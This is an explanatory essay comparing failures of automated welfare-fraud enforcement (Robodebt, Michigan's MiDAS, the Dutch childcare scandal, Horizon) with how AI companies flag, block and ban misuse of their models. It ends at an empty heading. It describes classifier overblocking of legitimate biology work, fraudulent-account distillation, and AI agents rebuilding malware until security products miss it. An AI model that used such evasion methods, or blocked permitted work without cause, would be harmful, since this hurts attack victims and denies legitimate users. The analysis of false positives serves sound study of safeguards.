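# What the failures of automated enforcement show about using AI to police AI misuse

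## What is automated enforcement, and why compare it with policing AI misuse?

Automated enforcement is the use of software to detect rule-breaking and to decide or trigger a penalty, with little or no human judgment in each case. A speed camera that photographs a number plate and triggers a fine is a familiar example. Governments have also used automated enforcement against welfare fraud, with software that compares what people told a benefits agency with what employers or the tax office recorded. A mismatch can lead to a debt or a penalty. Several of these programmes accused large numbers of innocent people, and official inquiries, auditors and courts have since reconstructed how this happened.

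Companies that run AI systems now do something similar to their own users. Misuse policing means monitoring how people use AI systems in order to block, ban or report those who use them dangerously, for instance to write malicious software or plan an attack. Classifiers do much of this work. These models sort items, such as messages or benefit claims, into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". Governments are considering whether to require more of this monitoring, so it matters whether the welfare failures are really a warning about misuse policing.

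### Four stages, and what goes wrong at each

Dana is an invented claimant in a country that pays unemployment benefit every two weeks. She works at a hotel for half the year and earns $1,000 a fortnight, or $13,000 in all. Then the hotel closes for the winter. She claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income.

The first stage is the flag, a system's signal that a person or message may have broken a rule, made before anyone has decided whether they did. The agency's software gets the figure for Dana's yearly income from the tax office and divides it by 26, which gives $500 a fortnight. She reported nothing in 13 of those fortnights, so the software records $6,500 of income that she appears to have hidden. Nothing has happened to her yet, and an official could clear the flag in a minute by looking at the dates on her payslips.

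The next step is the determination, the decision that Dana broke a rule. The software sends a message to her online account, giving her a few weeks to explain the gap. She stopped opening that account when she went back to work, so she doesn't answer, and the system closes the case as fraud.

The sanction is what the enforcer then does to the person, such as imposing a debt or a fine, banning them, refusing their request or reporting them to the police. The agency bills Dana for the benefit plus a penalty, and takes her tax refund to cover part of the bill.

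Redress, the last stage, means correcting the wrong decision and repairing the harm it did. Dana finds her payslips and appeals. Months later the agency cancels the debt and returns the refund, which corrects the decision. She still has to pay the late fees on her rent, so part of the harm remains unrepaired.

MiDAS, the system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to look for fraud, followed the same sequence. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described an automated flag that led to an automated questionnaire, then an automated determination, a notice and collection. The plaintiffs in the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) had gone through this process. The agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but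 the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it declared its own decisions void, and it later returned the money. Another plaintiff, Teddy Broe, missed the agency's notices because they went to an online account he no longer used.

Four kinds of failure recur in cases like these, and each has its place in the sequence.

Amplified error arises when the system flags a case. A bad rule in software can wrong far more people than a clerk who misreads one file, because it applies to everyone whose circumstances trigger it. Dividing by 26 gives the wrong answer for nearly every seasonal worker in Dana's country on the same day.

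At the determination stage, the danger is a reversed burden of proof, where the system's output counts as proof and the accused must prove innocence. Dana's silence decided her case, even though it wasn't evidence of anything. MiDAS worked the same way. Claimants who didn't return the questionnaire were found to have committed fraud, according to the summary of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

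Opacity begins when the agency announces its determination, and it causes most of its harm once the sanction starts. Dana learns that she owes money, but nobody tells her that the sum came from spreading her summer wages over the winter, the one fact she would need to respond. Michigan's state auditors concluded that the unemployment agency had to better explain to people why it accused them of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

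Weak redress is a failure at the final stage. An appeal may come too late or cost too much, or it may return the money without remedying the consequences of losing it. Michigan's agency at first rejected Broe's appeal as filed too late.

Each of these failures makes the others more harmful. A crude flag does little harm if a person with access to the payslips makes the determination, and a poor determination does less harm if the agency waits for the appeal before it collects. The harm a detector's errors cause therefore depends on the rest of the system as well as on the error rate.

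### What an error rate measures

Even the error rate is easy to misread, because people use the term for several different quantities. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 people, of whom 100 are cheating. The base rate, the share of the monitored population that is breaking the rule, is 0.1%. Suppose the software flags all 100 cheats and 1% of the 99,900 honest people, which comes to 999. That 1% is the false positive rate, the share of innocent people or harmless messages that the system flags.

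Now suppose the agency accuses everyone the software flagged. It makes 1,099 accusations, of which 999, or 91%, are wrong. This percentage is called the false discovery share. A minister could truthfully call the system 99% accurate, but the 91% would matter much more to someone who had been accused.

Another figure, the overturn rate, is the share of appeals that succeed. Agencies often already have it, but it covers only the people who appealed, who were a small minority in Michigan. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) lists 4,955 fraud cases that went through appeals and 62,784 in which the person never appealed.

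An accusation can also be wrong about a person's intent even when the facts behind it are accurate. In most of the Michigan fraud findings that the agency reversed, the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about explosives may be a chemistry student with no harmful intent.

### The four cases

The largest case by number of people is Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, as Justice Beach recounted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Commissioner Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

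The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency later reviewed cases against 49,910 people and reversed 85% of the unappealed fraud findings that the computer had made alone. The Michigan Auditor General audited the system in 2016, and state and federal courts examined it in the lawsuits already mentioned.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which ran from about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Parliament's second inquiry, which reported in February 2024, concluded that government, parliament and the courts had all failed the people affected, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

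In the British case, the Post Office began installing a computer system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. From 2000, the Post Office and other prosecutors used Horizon's figures to convict branch managers and staff of theft, fraud and false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a statutory public inquiry, reports roughly 1,000 convictions and about 10,000 people eligible for financial redress.

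Horizon differs from the other cases because it was accounting software, not a system built to detect fraud. Its bugs sometimes produced shortfalls that did not exist, and people chose to investigate and prosecute while maintaining that the data was reliable. On a strict reading of the definition at the start, this is hardly automated enforcement. It still belongs here because people treated the shortfall figures as flags and then, in court, as proof. We can therefore learn a good deal about determinations from Horizon, but nothing about how well fraud detectors detect fraud.

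The other three cases weren't failures of advanced technology either. Robodebt's central operation was the division in Dana's story. Officials spread a person's income evenly across a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge who approved an earlier settlement pointed out that the two figures were unlikely to match, because many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. MiDAS ran on "logic trees", chains of if-then rules, and the federal district court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Averaging caused much of the harm there too. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through its review, reported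 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had had some involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had originally averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter. The Dutch inquiry put much of the blame on how politicians and officials wrote and applied the law, under which the state treated people who had made small mistakes as fraudsters.

The simplicity of the old rules does not settle whether AI would do better, and there are reasonable guesses both ways. An optimist would say that a modern classifier would never make a mistake as crude as dividing by 26. A pessimist would reply that these institutions took years to act on an error a schoolchild could follow, and are unlikely to do better with a model whose workings nobody can read.

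### When does an old case count as evidence?

People compare these cases with misuse policing because both involve watching very large populations for rare wrongdoing and acting on a machine's output. Commissioner Holmes wrote in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) that the evidence before her showed very little fraud in the welfare system. Presumably only a small share of the people who use AI systems want help with an attack, so the arithmetic behind the 999 false accusations could apply to them too.

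The four stages also apply to policing AI misuse. A classifier flags a message, and the company or its software determines that the user broke the rules. The sanction is a refusal, a ban or a referral, in which the company reports the user to the police or another authority. Redress, where it exists, begins with an appeal. When an employee reviews the flag, there is also a risk of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

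But a past case that resembles a new system only in outline is just an analogy. To count as evidence about the new system, the case must also share the mechanism that caused the failure, the incentives of those in charge, and the stakes.

The mechanism is the hardest part to state fairly. A description as narrow as "the system averaged people's wages" applies to no AI company, while one as broad as "computers make mistakes" applies to all of them. A useful description would let someone predict the failure in advance. "The enforcer counts silence as guilt" meets that standard, because anyone can check whether an AI company does the same and say what will follow if it does.

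Incentives are what the enforcer gains from an accusation and loses from a false one. The Australian government adopted Robodebt as a budget measure. Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, before it brought in MiDAS, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. An agency that collects money from the people it accuses profits from its mistakes until someone makes it pay the money back. An AI company loses revenue when it bans a paying customer, so it has a financial reason to avoid bans, though it may fear headlines about a missed attacker far more than the loss of one subscription.

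The stakes include both what a wrongly accused person loses and what the public loses when a guilty person goes undetected. Some of the Horizon defendants went to prison or became bankrupt. Most wrongly banned chatbot users will lose much less, though a referral to the police could quickly make their losses as serious. An undetected benefit cheat costs the state some money, but an undetected user who is building a weapon could kill people, and that might justify a number of false alarms that would be indefensible in a benefits office.

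A case can meet this test for one failure but not another, so the test has to be applied to each failure separately. Horizon, for example, may be good evidence about what happens when an institution treats a computer's output as proof, but it is not evidence about false flags.

Nobody can calculate from these four cases how often automated enforcement fails, however closely they resemble the policing of AI misuse. They are famous because they went badly wrong, and fraud software that works tolerably well does not lead to a royal commission. The cases can show that a failure is possible and how it unfolds.

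## How is dangerous use of AI detected and punished today?

AI companies go through the same four stages as a benefits agency, but they can finish the first three before the user sees an answer. Within seconds, software can flag a request, rule on it and impose a sanction by blocking it. For some users, the company then carries out a slower review of the account's history and decides whether to close the account.

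Most public information about how AI companies detect and punish dangerous use comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described much of its detection system, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes regular reports on people it has banned. Each company chooses which cases to describe, so the reports are better evidence of what the systems can catch than of how they treat ordinary users.

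### What the companies look for

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance of dissidents, fraud, and biological research that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's rules also forbid inciting violence, according to its Transparency Hub. OpenAI can warn users over sexual content involving minors, harassment or phishing, as it explains in the help page *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*

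Detection is easiest when the content is itself the offence. Software can reduce a known child abuse image to a hash, a short code that identifies it. Anthropic compares the hashes of uploaded images with databases of known material, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, and 12,614 came from hash matching. New images aren't in the databases, so a classifier has to detect them from what they show. Classifiers produced another 2,018 reports.

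Biology and computer security are harder to police, because a scientist and a poisoner can ask the same question. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make its victims' blood pressure crash (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Security staff search software for the same weaknesses that criminals seek. People in the field call such work dual-use.

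Fraud may not show up in any single message. A China-based app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on a network of dating apps. The personalities chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026, and the studio advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and nobody could have detected the deception from one conversation.

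### From a message to an investigation

Omar, another invented example, tests companies' computer security for a living. He asks Fable 5, a Claude model that Anthropic released in 2026, to write code that exploits a flaw in a client's server. The model's training may lead it to decline. Either way, separate classifiers check the exchange as it happens.

These classifiers are Claude models that Anthropic has instructed or retrained to spot particular violations, and several can run on the same conversation. Fable 5's cybersecurity check has two steps, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. A probe first screens the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for signs of misuse. A classifier then makes the final decision on anything the probe flags. Mitchell (2026) explained in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*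 that Anthropic allows some cyber requests, monitors others and blocks the rest, so Omar could get his code and still have the request monitored.

People decide what a classifier should block and how cautious it should be. For biology, Anthropic's staff write a "constitution", a set of rules that separates permitted from restricted content, and train the classifier on data that follows it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. In August 2026 it introduced a more precise classifier, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic still deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

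Other clues come from the account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a few accounts that drafted emails to American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, worked mainland office hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI concluded that they were probably in China. Many honest people share all three habits, but here the habits looked suspicious because the same accounts had also asked about federal building locations and face-swapping software.

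An account can look suspicious even when the request doesn't. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a user drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus. But the account was new, its email address was randomly generated, and its logins came through relay computers that a network of banned accounts had also used.

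Human investigators can then reconstruct the activity, but they need stored conversations to do so. Fable users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### The ladder of sanctions

A refusal is the mildest sanction. It barely inconveniences the user and may do little to stop the misuse. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

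The next step up is a fallback to a weaker model. When a classifier flags a biology question to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of the dangerous parts of biology. Users can see the switch, although Mowshowitz recounted that Anthropic had at first planned to alter some requests secretly. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions in early usage ran without any fallback. The remaining sessions include requests that Anthropic meant to block, so their share isn't a false positive rate.

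A warning leaves the account open. OpenAI presents it as a chance to change behaviour and allows users to appeal, but further violations can lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. Anthropic can also warn, suspend or terminate users. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 but doesn't separate the bans a person approved from those imposed by software alone, so outsiders can't tell from the total how often a ban involves human judgment.

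Companies can also try to keep banned users from returning. When OpenAI acted against scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet, it closed accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Companies sometimes also refer users to the authorities.

### Region, age and resale

The same systems also enforce rules about who can use AI, not just what they ask it. Anthropic limits its Claude app to adults, and its classifiers flag users who mention in conversation that they are younger. It also doesn't offer Claude in some countries, including China. People there often buy access from resellers, who open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen payment cards.

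The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller's account that more than a dozen unrelated customers were using. Welfare agencies knew which person they were accusing, but a ban on this account would affect every customer, whatever each had been doing.

Some of the largest operations involve distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI has linked over 15,000 accounts to a similar campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Anthropic argues that copied models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep its safeguards. They also compete with the original models, so the companies that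 own the originals have much less financial reason than usual to avoid banning the accounts involved.

Companies can also prove that a user broke regional restrictions more easily than that the user meant harm. Two researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, in projects that could have led to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic's classifiers mostly allowed the work because they are designed to keep novices away from known biological weapons. In May 2026 the company banned the researchers' accounts for evading its regional restrictions. It withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. A ban like this can be correct under the rule the company cites even if the company doesn't know whether the user was dangerous.

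### What enforcement has caught

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most systematic public study of banned users. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selected because they had enough detail to analyse. Guru, Moix and Klein summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

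Most of the activity was preparation. About 560 of the accounts, or 67%, used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which is getting from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The 54 lateral-movement accounts averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

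That rise probably reflects some real change in how attackers use AI, but the paper acknowledges that better detection may have contributed to it. The sample is also limited to people Anthropic had already judged guilty, so it can't show how many bans were mistaken or how many attackers escaped notice.

The scoring method would also be a poor way to decide whom to punish. The score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm, so a novice with no bad intent who accidentally produced a self-spreading attack program would still get a substantial score. Guru and colleagues chose this method because they wanted to know which activity deserved defenders' attention.

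Their most awkward finding for classifier builders is that the worst attackers can look ordinary. One espionage campaign used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, yet several low-risk accounts had used more. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. A classifier that checks one request at a time could easily miss this, which gives companies a reason to collect more information about every account.

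OpenAI's reports for 2026 describe more cases of fraud and propaganda. In one case from February, a network probably based in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted them, and human scammers then used ChatGPT to press them for larger and larger payments. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice, which made detection fairly easy. OpenAI thought the network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers had typed and couldn't verify their claims.

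In August, OpenAI banned Russian users who had hidden behind VPNs while promoting a dubious think tank (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). OpenAI's October report described a fake research centre in Latin America run by Russian operatives. The centre had recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). So even when a company correctly identifies a hostile operation, some of the people working for it may be innocent.

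When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Vetted access

Omar can apply for looser classifier restrictions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is open to security professionals. According to the help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Anthropic blocks two categories of cyber activity. The first is work with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, which the programme doesn't unlock. The second is high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, which Omar wants to do and applicants can request access to.

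People outside the programme can still ask Claude to review code or find weaknesses in their own software, but Anthropic warns that the classifiers may interrupt them if they analyse malware or test an exploit. In October 2026 the company replaced the programme's single level of access with three. According to a later version of the help page, the programme now also covers Anthropic's Mythos models, and only paying customers can apply. Anthropic had earlier given Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

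A separate Life Sciences Verification Program offers professional biologists several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic concluded from its experience with the toxin researchers that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, so a classifier alone can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. This is partly why it thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

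Vetting assesses the person instead of the message, which is somewhat easier. It should help Omar, if he can prove who he is and what he does. But a virologist's credentials don't show what they intend to do, so it is less clear how well vetting would screen out the people in Anthropic's own biology cases, some of whom had institutional backing and expertise.

### Proposals for more monitoring

In the most concrete recent step, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in November 2026, writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic itself judges when they are good enough for releases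 to resume.

Amodei also wants legislation. In June he called for mandatory testing for cyber and biological risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out five principles for a law, including risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. These are still proposals as of December 2026. None of the five would require companies to monitor users, though a company that must assess the risk of misuse would have a strong reason to watch for it. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, says AI regulation will be a top priority for his party's new majority.

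In its September report, Anthropic argues that providers of advanced biological capabilities will need information about accounts and institutions to check that users are legitimate, and will need to retain data to detect misuse. The company already does some of this with its own customers.

Others would put checks at the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Such checks could cover people who build or run their own models, whose activity Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers don't monitor. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule.

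US law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. A duty to report planned violence would be much harder to apply, because a company can match a known image to a database but has to interpret a threat.

### The case for automation

Supporters of automated policing point first to the volume of use. The dating-app studio alone generated about 2.36 million Claude messages in two weeks. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, reading them all would take more than 6,500 hours, enough to occupy about 80 full-time reviewers for those two weeks. No company could do this for every customer, and most users would presumably not want it to.

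Their other argument is that attacks move so quickly that a reviewer who opened the file the next morning would often be too late. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software and rebuild the software until the products no longer detected it.

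Both arguments are strong at the first stage, because only software can screen every message and block a dangerous answer before the user receives it. They are weaker for the heavier sanctions, because a company can suspend an account at once to stop an attack, then have a person review the evidence before making the ban permanent or calling the police. Whether it can afford enough reviewers depends on how many accounts the software flags and how many of those belong to someone like Omar.

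## Why do automated systems accuse so many innocent people?

Automated systems can accuse many innocent people for two separate reasons. First, when very few people break a rule, even an accurate detector will flag more innocent people than guilty ones. Second, a wrong rule, such as dividing a seasonal worker's yearly income by 26, misjudges everyone whose circumstances it doesn't fit. News reports tend to call both problems "errors", but they need different remedies. A second check on each flag can remove many of the mistakes that occur because violations are rare, but it won't correct those caused by a wrong rule if it applies the same rule again.

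### When the guilty are rare

Three quantities determine how many of a system's flags are correct. Let p be the base rate, s the share of guilty people the system flags, and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is then

s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the share of monitored people who are guilty and flagged. The bottom adds the share who are innocent and flagged. One minus the fraction is the false discovery share, which is the proportion of flagged people who are innocent.

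Suppose an AI company has 100 million users and 1,000 of them are dangerous. (The 1,000 is a guess, and the company would have to guess too.) Its classifier flags 95% of the dangerous users and only 0.1% of the innocent ones. That produces 950 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

Catching more of the guilty barely changes this. A classifier that caught all 1,000 would produce only 50 more correct flags, against 100,000 wrong ones. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more, but it would have to fall to about one in 105,000 innocent users before half the flags were correct.

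Checking each flag a second time would make the flags much more accurate, but most of the people still flagged could be innocent. Suppose the second check confirms 95% of the guilty people it receives and only 5% of the innocent ones. About 15% of the remaining flags would then be correct.

Even that result generously assumes that the second check confirms only 5% of the innocent people who reach it. These 100,000 people are not typical users, because a classifier has already flagged their messages. If the second check relies on the same clues, it will tend to make mistakes about the same people. If it confirms half of them, it achieves very little, because fewer than 2% of the remaining flags are correct.

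| | Dangerous users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 950 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check makes its own mistakes | 903 | 5,000 | 15% |
| Second check repeats the first one's mistakes | 903 | 50,000 | 1.8% |

Some evidence suggests that AI classifiers share mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared several detectors that Anthropic had trained to spot requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Two classifiers built from separate language models agreed more often than a classifier and a probe did, and the classifier and probe worked better as a pair. The researchers measured this on testers' attempts to extract dangerous information, so the results are direct evidence about missed attacks but only indirect evidence about false alarms.

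Small error rates also add up over time. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless messages, someone who sends 1,000 of them has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of at least one false flag. If 100 million users each sent that many, about 9.5 million would be falsely flagged at least once. This calculation assumes that errors are independent from one message to the next. People ask about the same subjects repeatedly, so the number affected is probably lower, and some of them will get many false flags.

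### When the rule is wrong

Robodebt would have accused innocent people even if fraud had been common. Suppose an Australian with Dana's work pattern earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then spends the next 13 on benefit with no income. Their average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software wrongly counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefit.

The average understates the person's income by A$1,000 a fortnight in the half of the year they work, which cancels out the overstatement in the other half. But nobody claims unemployment benefit while working full-time, so the software has no benefit payments to compare with the understated income. People claim when their income is low, which is when a yearly average overstates it. Almost all the mistakes therefore count against the claimant.

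Few people on benefits had the steady income that the method required. An expert who analysed government data for the Robodebt royal commission reported in The Conversation that, among recipients who had income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income across the financial year. The share was around 5% for the main unemployment payment and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Overall, more than 80% had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

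Students were especially at risk because the Australian tax year begins in July and the academic year begins around February. Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. The software spread her wages into the months when she was receiving a student payment.

A rule like this accuses so many innocent people because it flags most honest claimants, not because cheating is rare. Suppose that one claimant in ten is cheating, and that the rule flags 95% of the cheats and 90% of the honest people. Only 10.5% of its flags are correct, compared with 10% if the agency chose claimants at random.

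Michigan made the same mistake with quarterly wages. The state's unemployment agency asked employers to break each quarter's total down by week. When an employer didn't, the agency's MiDAS software divided the total by 13 and assumed the person had earned that amount every week. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off at the start of February, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The agency later claimed that he had earned $723.62 a week for the whole quarter, including the weeks when he had no job.

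Averaging can produce identical figures for every week. The agency told another claimant, Khadija Cole, that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks and had been overpaid by $362 in each of them. These figures suggest that the agency had no record of what she earned in any particular week. They don't prove her innocent, and she later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, Judge David Lawson had no objection to using averaging to decide whom to investigate, but he objected to finding someone guilty of fraud on that basis alone.

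### How MiDAS worked

Michigan built MiDAS after the 2007–2009 recession left its unemployment agency deep in debt. In March 2011 the governor signed a law that cut benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and paid for software to detect fraud. The system cost more than $47 million, and Undark reported that the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud claims. A contractor had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because the penalty seemed too harsh. Their reluctance had presumably protected some innocent people.

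MiDAS first compared claimants' records with employers' quarterly reports and flagged anyone who had received both wages and benefits in the same quarter. Almost everyone who loses a job partway through a quarter and promptly claims benefits fits that description, so the flag alone was weak evidence of fraud.

The software then sent the claimant two questions: whether they had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they had been entitled to benefits. The second came with a list of possible answers. If a claimant chose "I needed the money", MiDAS classified the case as intentional fraud, even if they had denied giving false information on purpose. It did the same if they answered that someone else had filed or certified the claim for them. Failure to reply within 10 days, or 14 by post, also counted as fraud.

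This rule was wrong in a more serious way than averaging. Under Michigan law, fraud requires intent, and Lawson found that the software had no way to determine whether a claimant had meant to mislead anyone. Better wage data would not have fixed this, because MiDAS could at most establish that two records disagreed. Its logic trees then turned that disagreement into a finding of intent.

The agency resolved other disagreements in the employer's favor. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit her cleaning job, which would have made her ineligible for benefits. Colvin said she had been suspended, heard nothing more and assumed she had lost the job. According to a lawyer who represented her, the agency had programmed MiDAS to assume that the employer was right in such cases. When the employer finally testified in 2019, she acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other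 workers.

MiDAS also searched claims from the previous six years. Each extra quarter it searched increased the chance of a false mismatch, much as each extra message a classifier checks increases the chance of a false positive. Many of the people MiDAS sent questions to had stopped receiving benefits long before and had no reason to expect a letter.

Some records were also apparently lost when the agency moved off its 30-year-old mainframe, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which reprints a Detroit Free Press investigation. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly told the agency that he quit his job in August 2013. MiDAS went live that October and accused him of fraud anyway. At the hearing in April 2014, the agency's own representative conceded that Kester had not committed fraud, and the judge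 blamed a "glitch" in the new system.

The gaps extended beyond old records. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in a filing system that MiDAS could not read. The software also failed to detect that Gregory Saltzman hadn't registered for work, and the agency kept paying him, then accused him of fraud for taking the money. The judge pointed out that failing to register doesn't improve a person's chances of getting benefits.

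Agency officials would neither confirm nor deny that the transfer had gone wrong, so the number of people affected is unknown. But judges were describing the problem more than fifteen months before August 2015, when the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone.

### What the 93% figure measures

The agency's first review covered 22,427 automated determinations. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that the agency put the share at 93%, and accounts of MiDAS have cited that figure ever since.

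The 93% figure for MiDAS is a false discovery share, meaning that 20,965 of its 22,427 accusations were wrong. People often call it the system's error rate, which wrongly suggests that MiDAS misjudged 93% of the claimants it checked. The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants who were wrongly accused, counting everyone whose records the software searched, including those it didn't accuse. If it searched the records of a million honest claimants, for example, that rate would be about 2%.

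The 93% figure has other weaknesses. Lawson noted that in a later, wider review, examiners overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to respond. Some of those claimants may have committed fraud. The reversals show that the agency had not proved fraud, which justifies cancelling the penalties, but they are not a reliable count of innocent claimants.

It is also hard to tell how many decisions the computer made, partly because "automatic" could mean several things. Staff could carry out almost any step, and could decide a case by following the same logic trees as the computer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency once estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud determinations in this period might have been automatic, but its final count in August 2017 classed 40,195 of the 62,784 unappealed cases, or 64%, as resolved by computer. The exact share of wrong accusations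 depends on which cases are included and what a reversal proves, but most of the computer's accusations were reversed, 93% according to the first review and 85% according to the final count.

### How often misuse classifiers get it wrong

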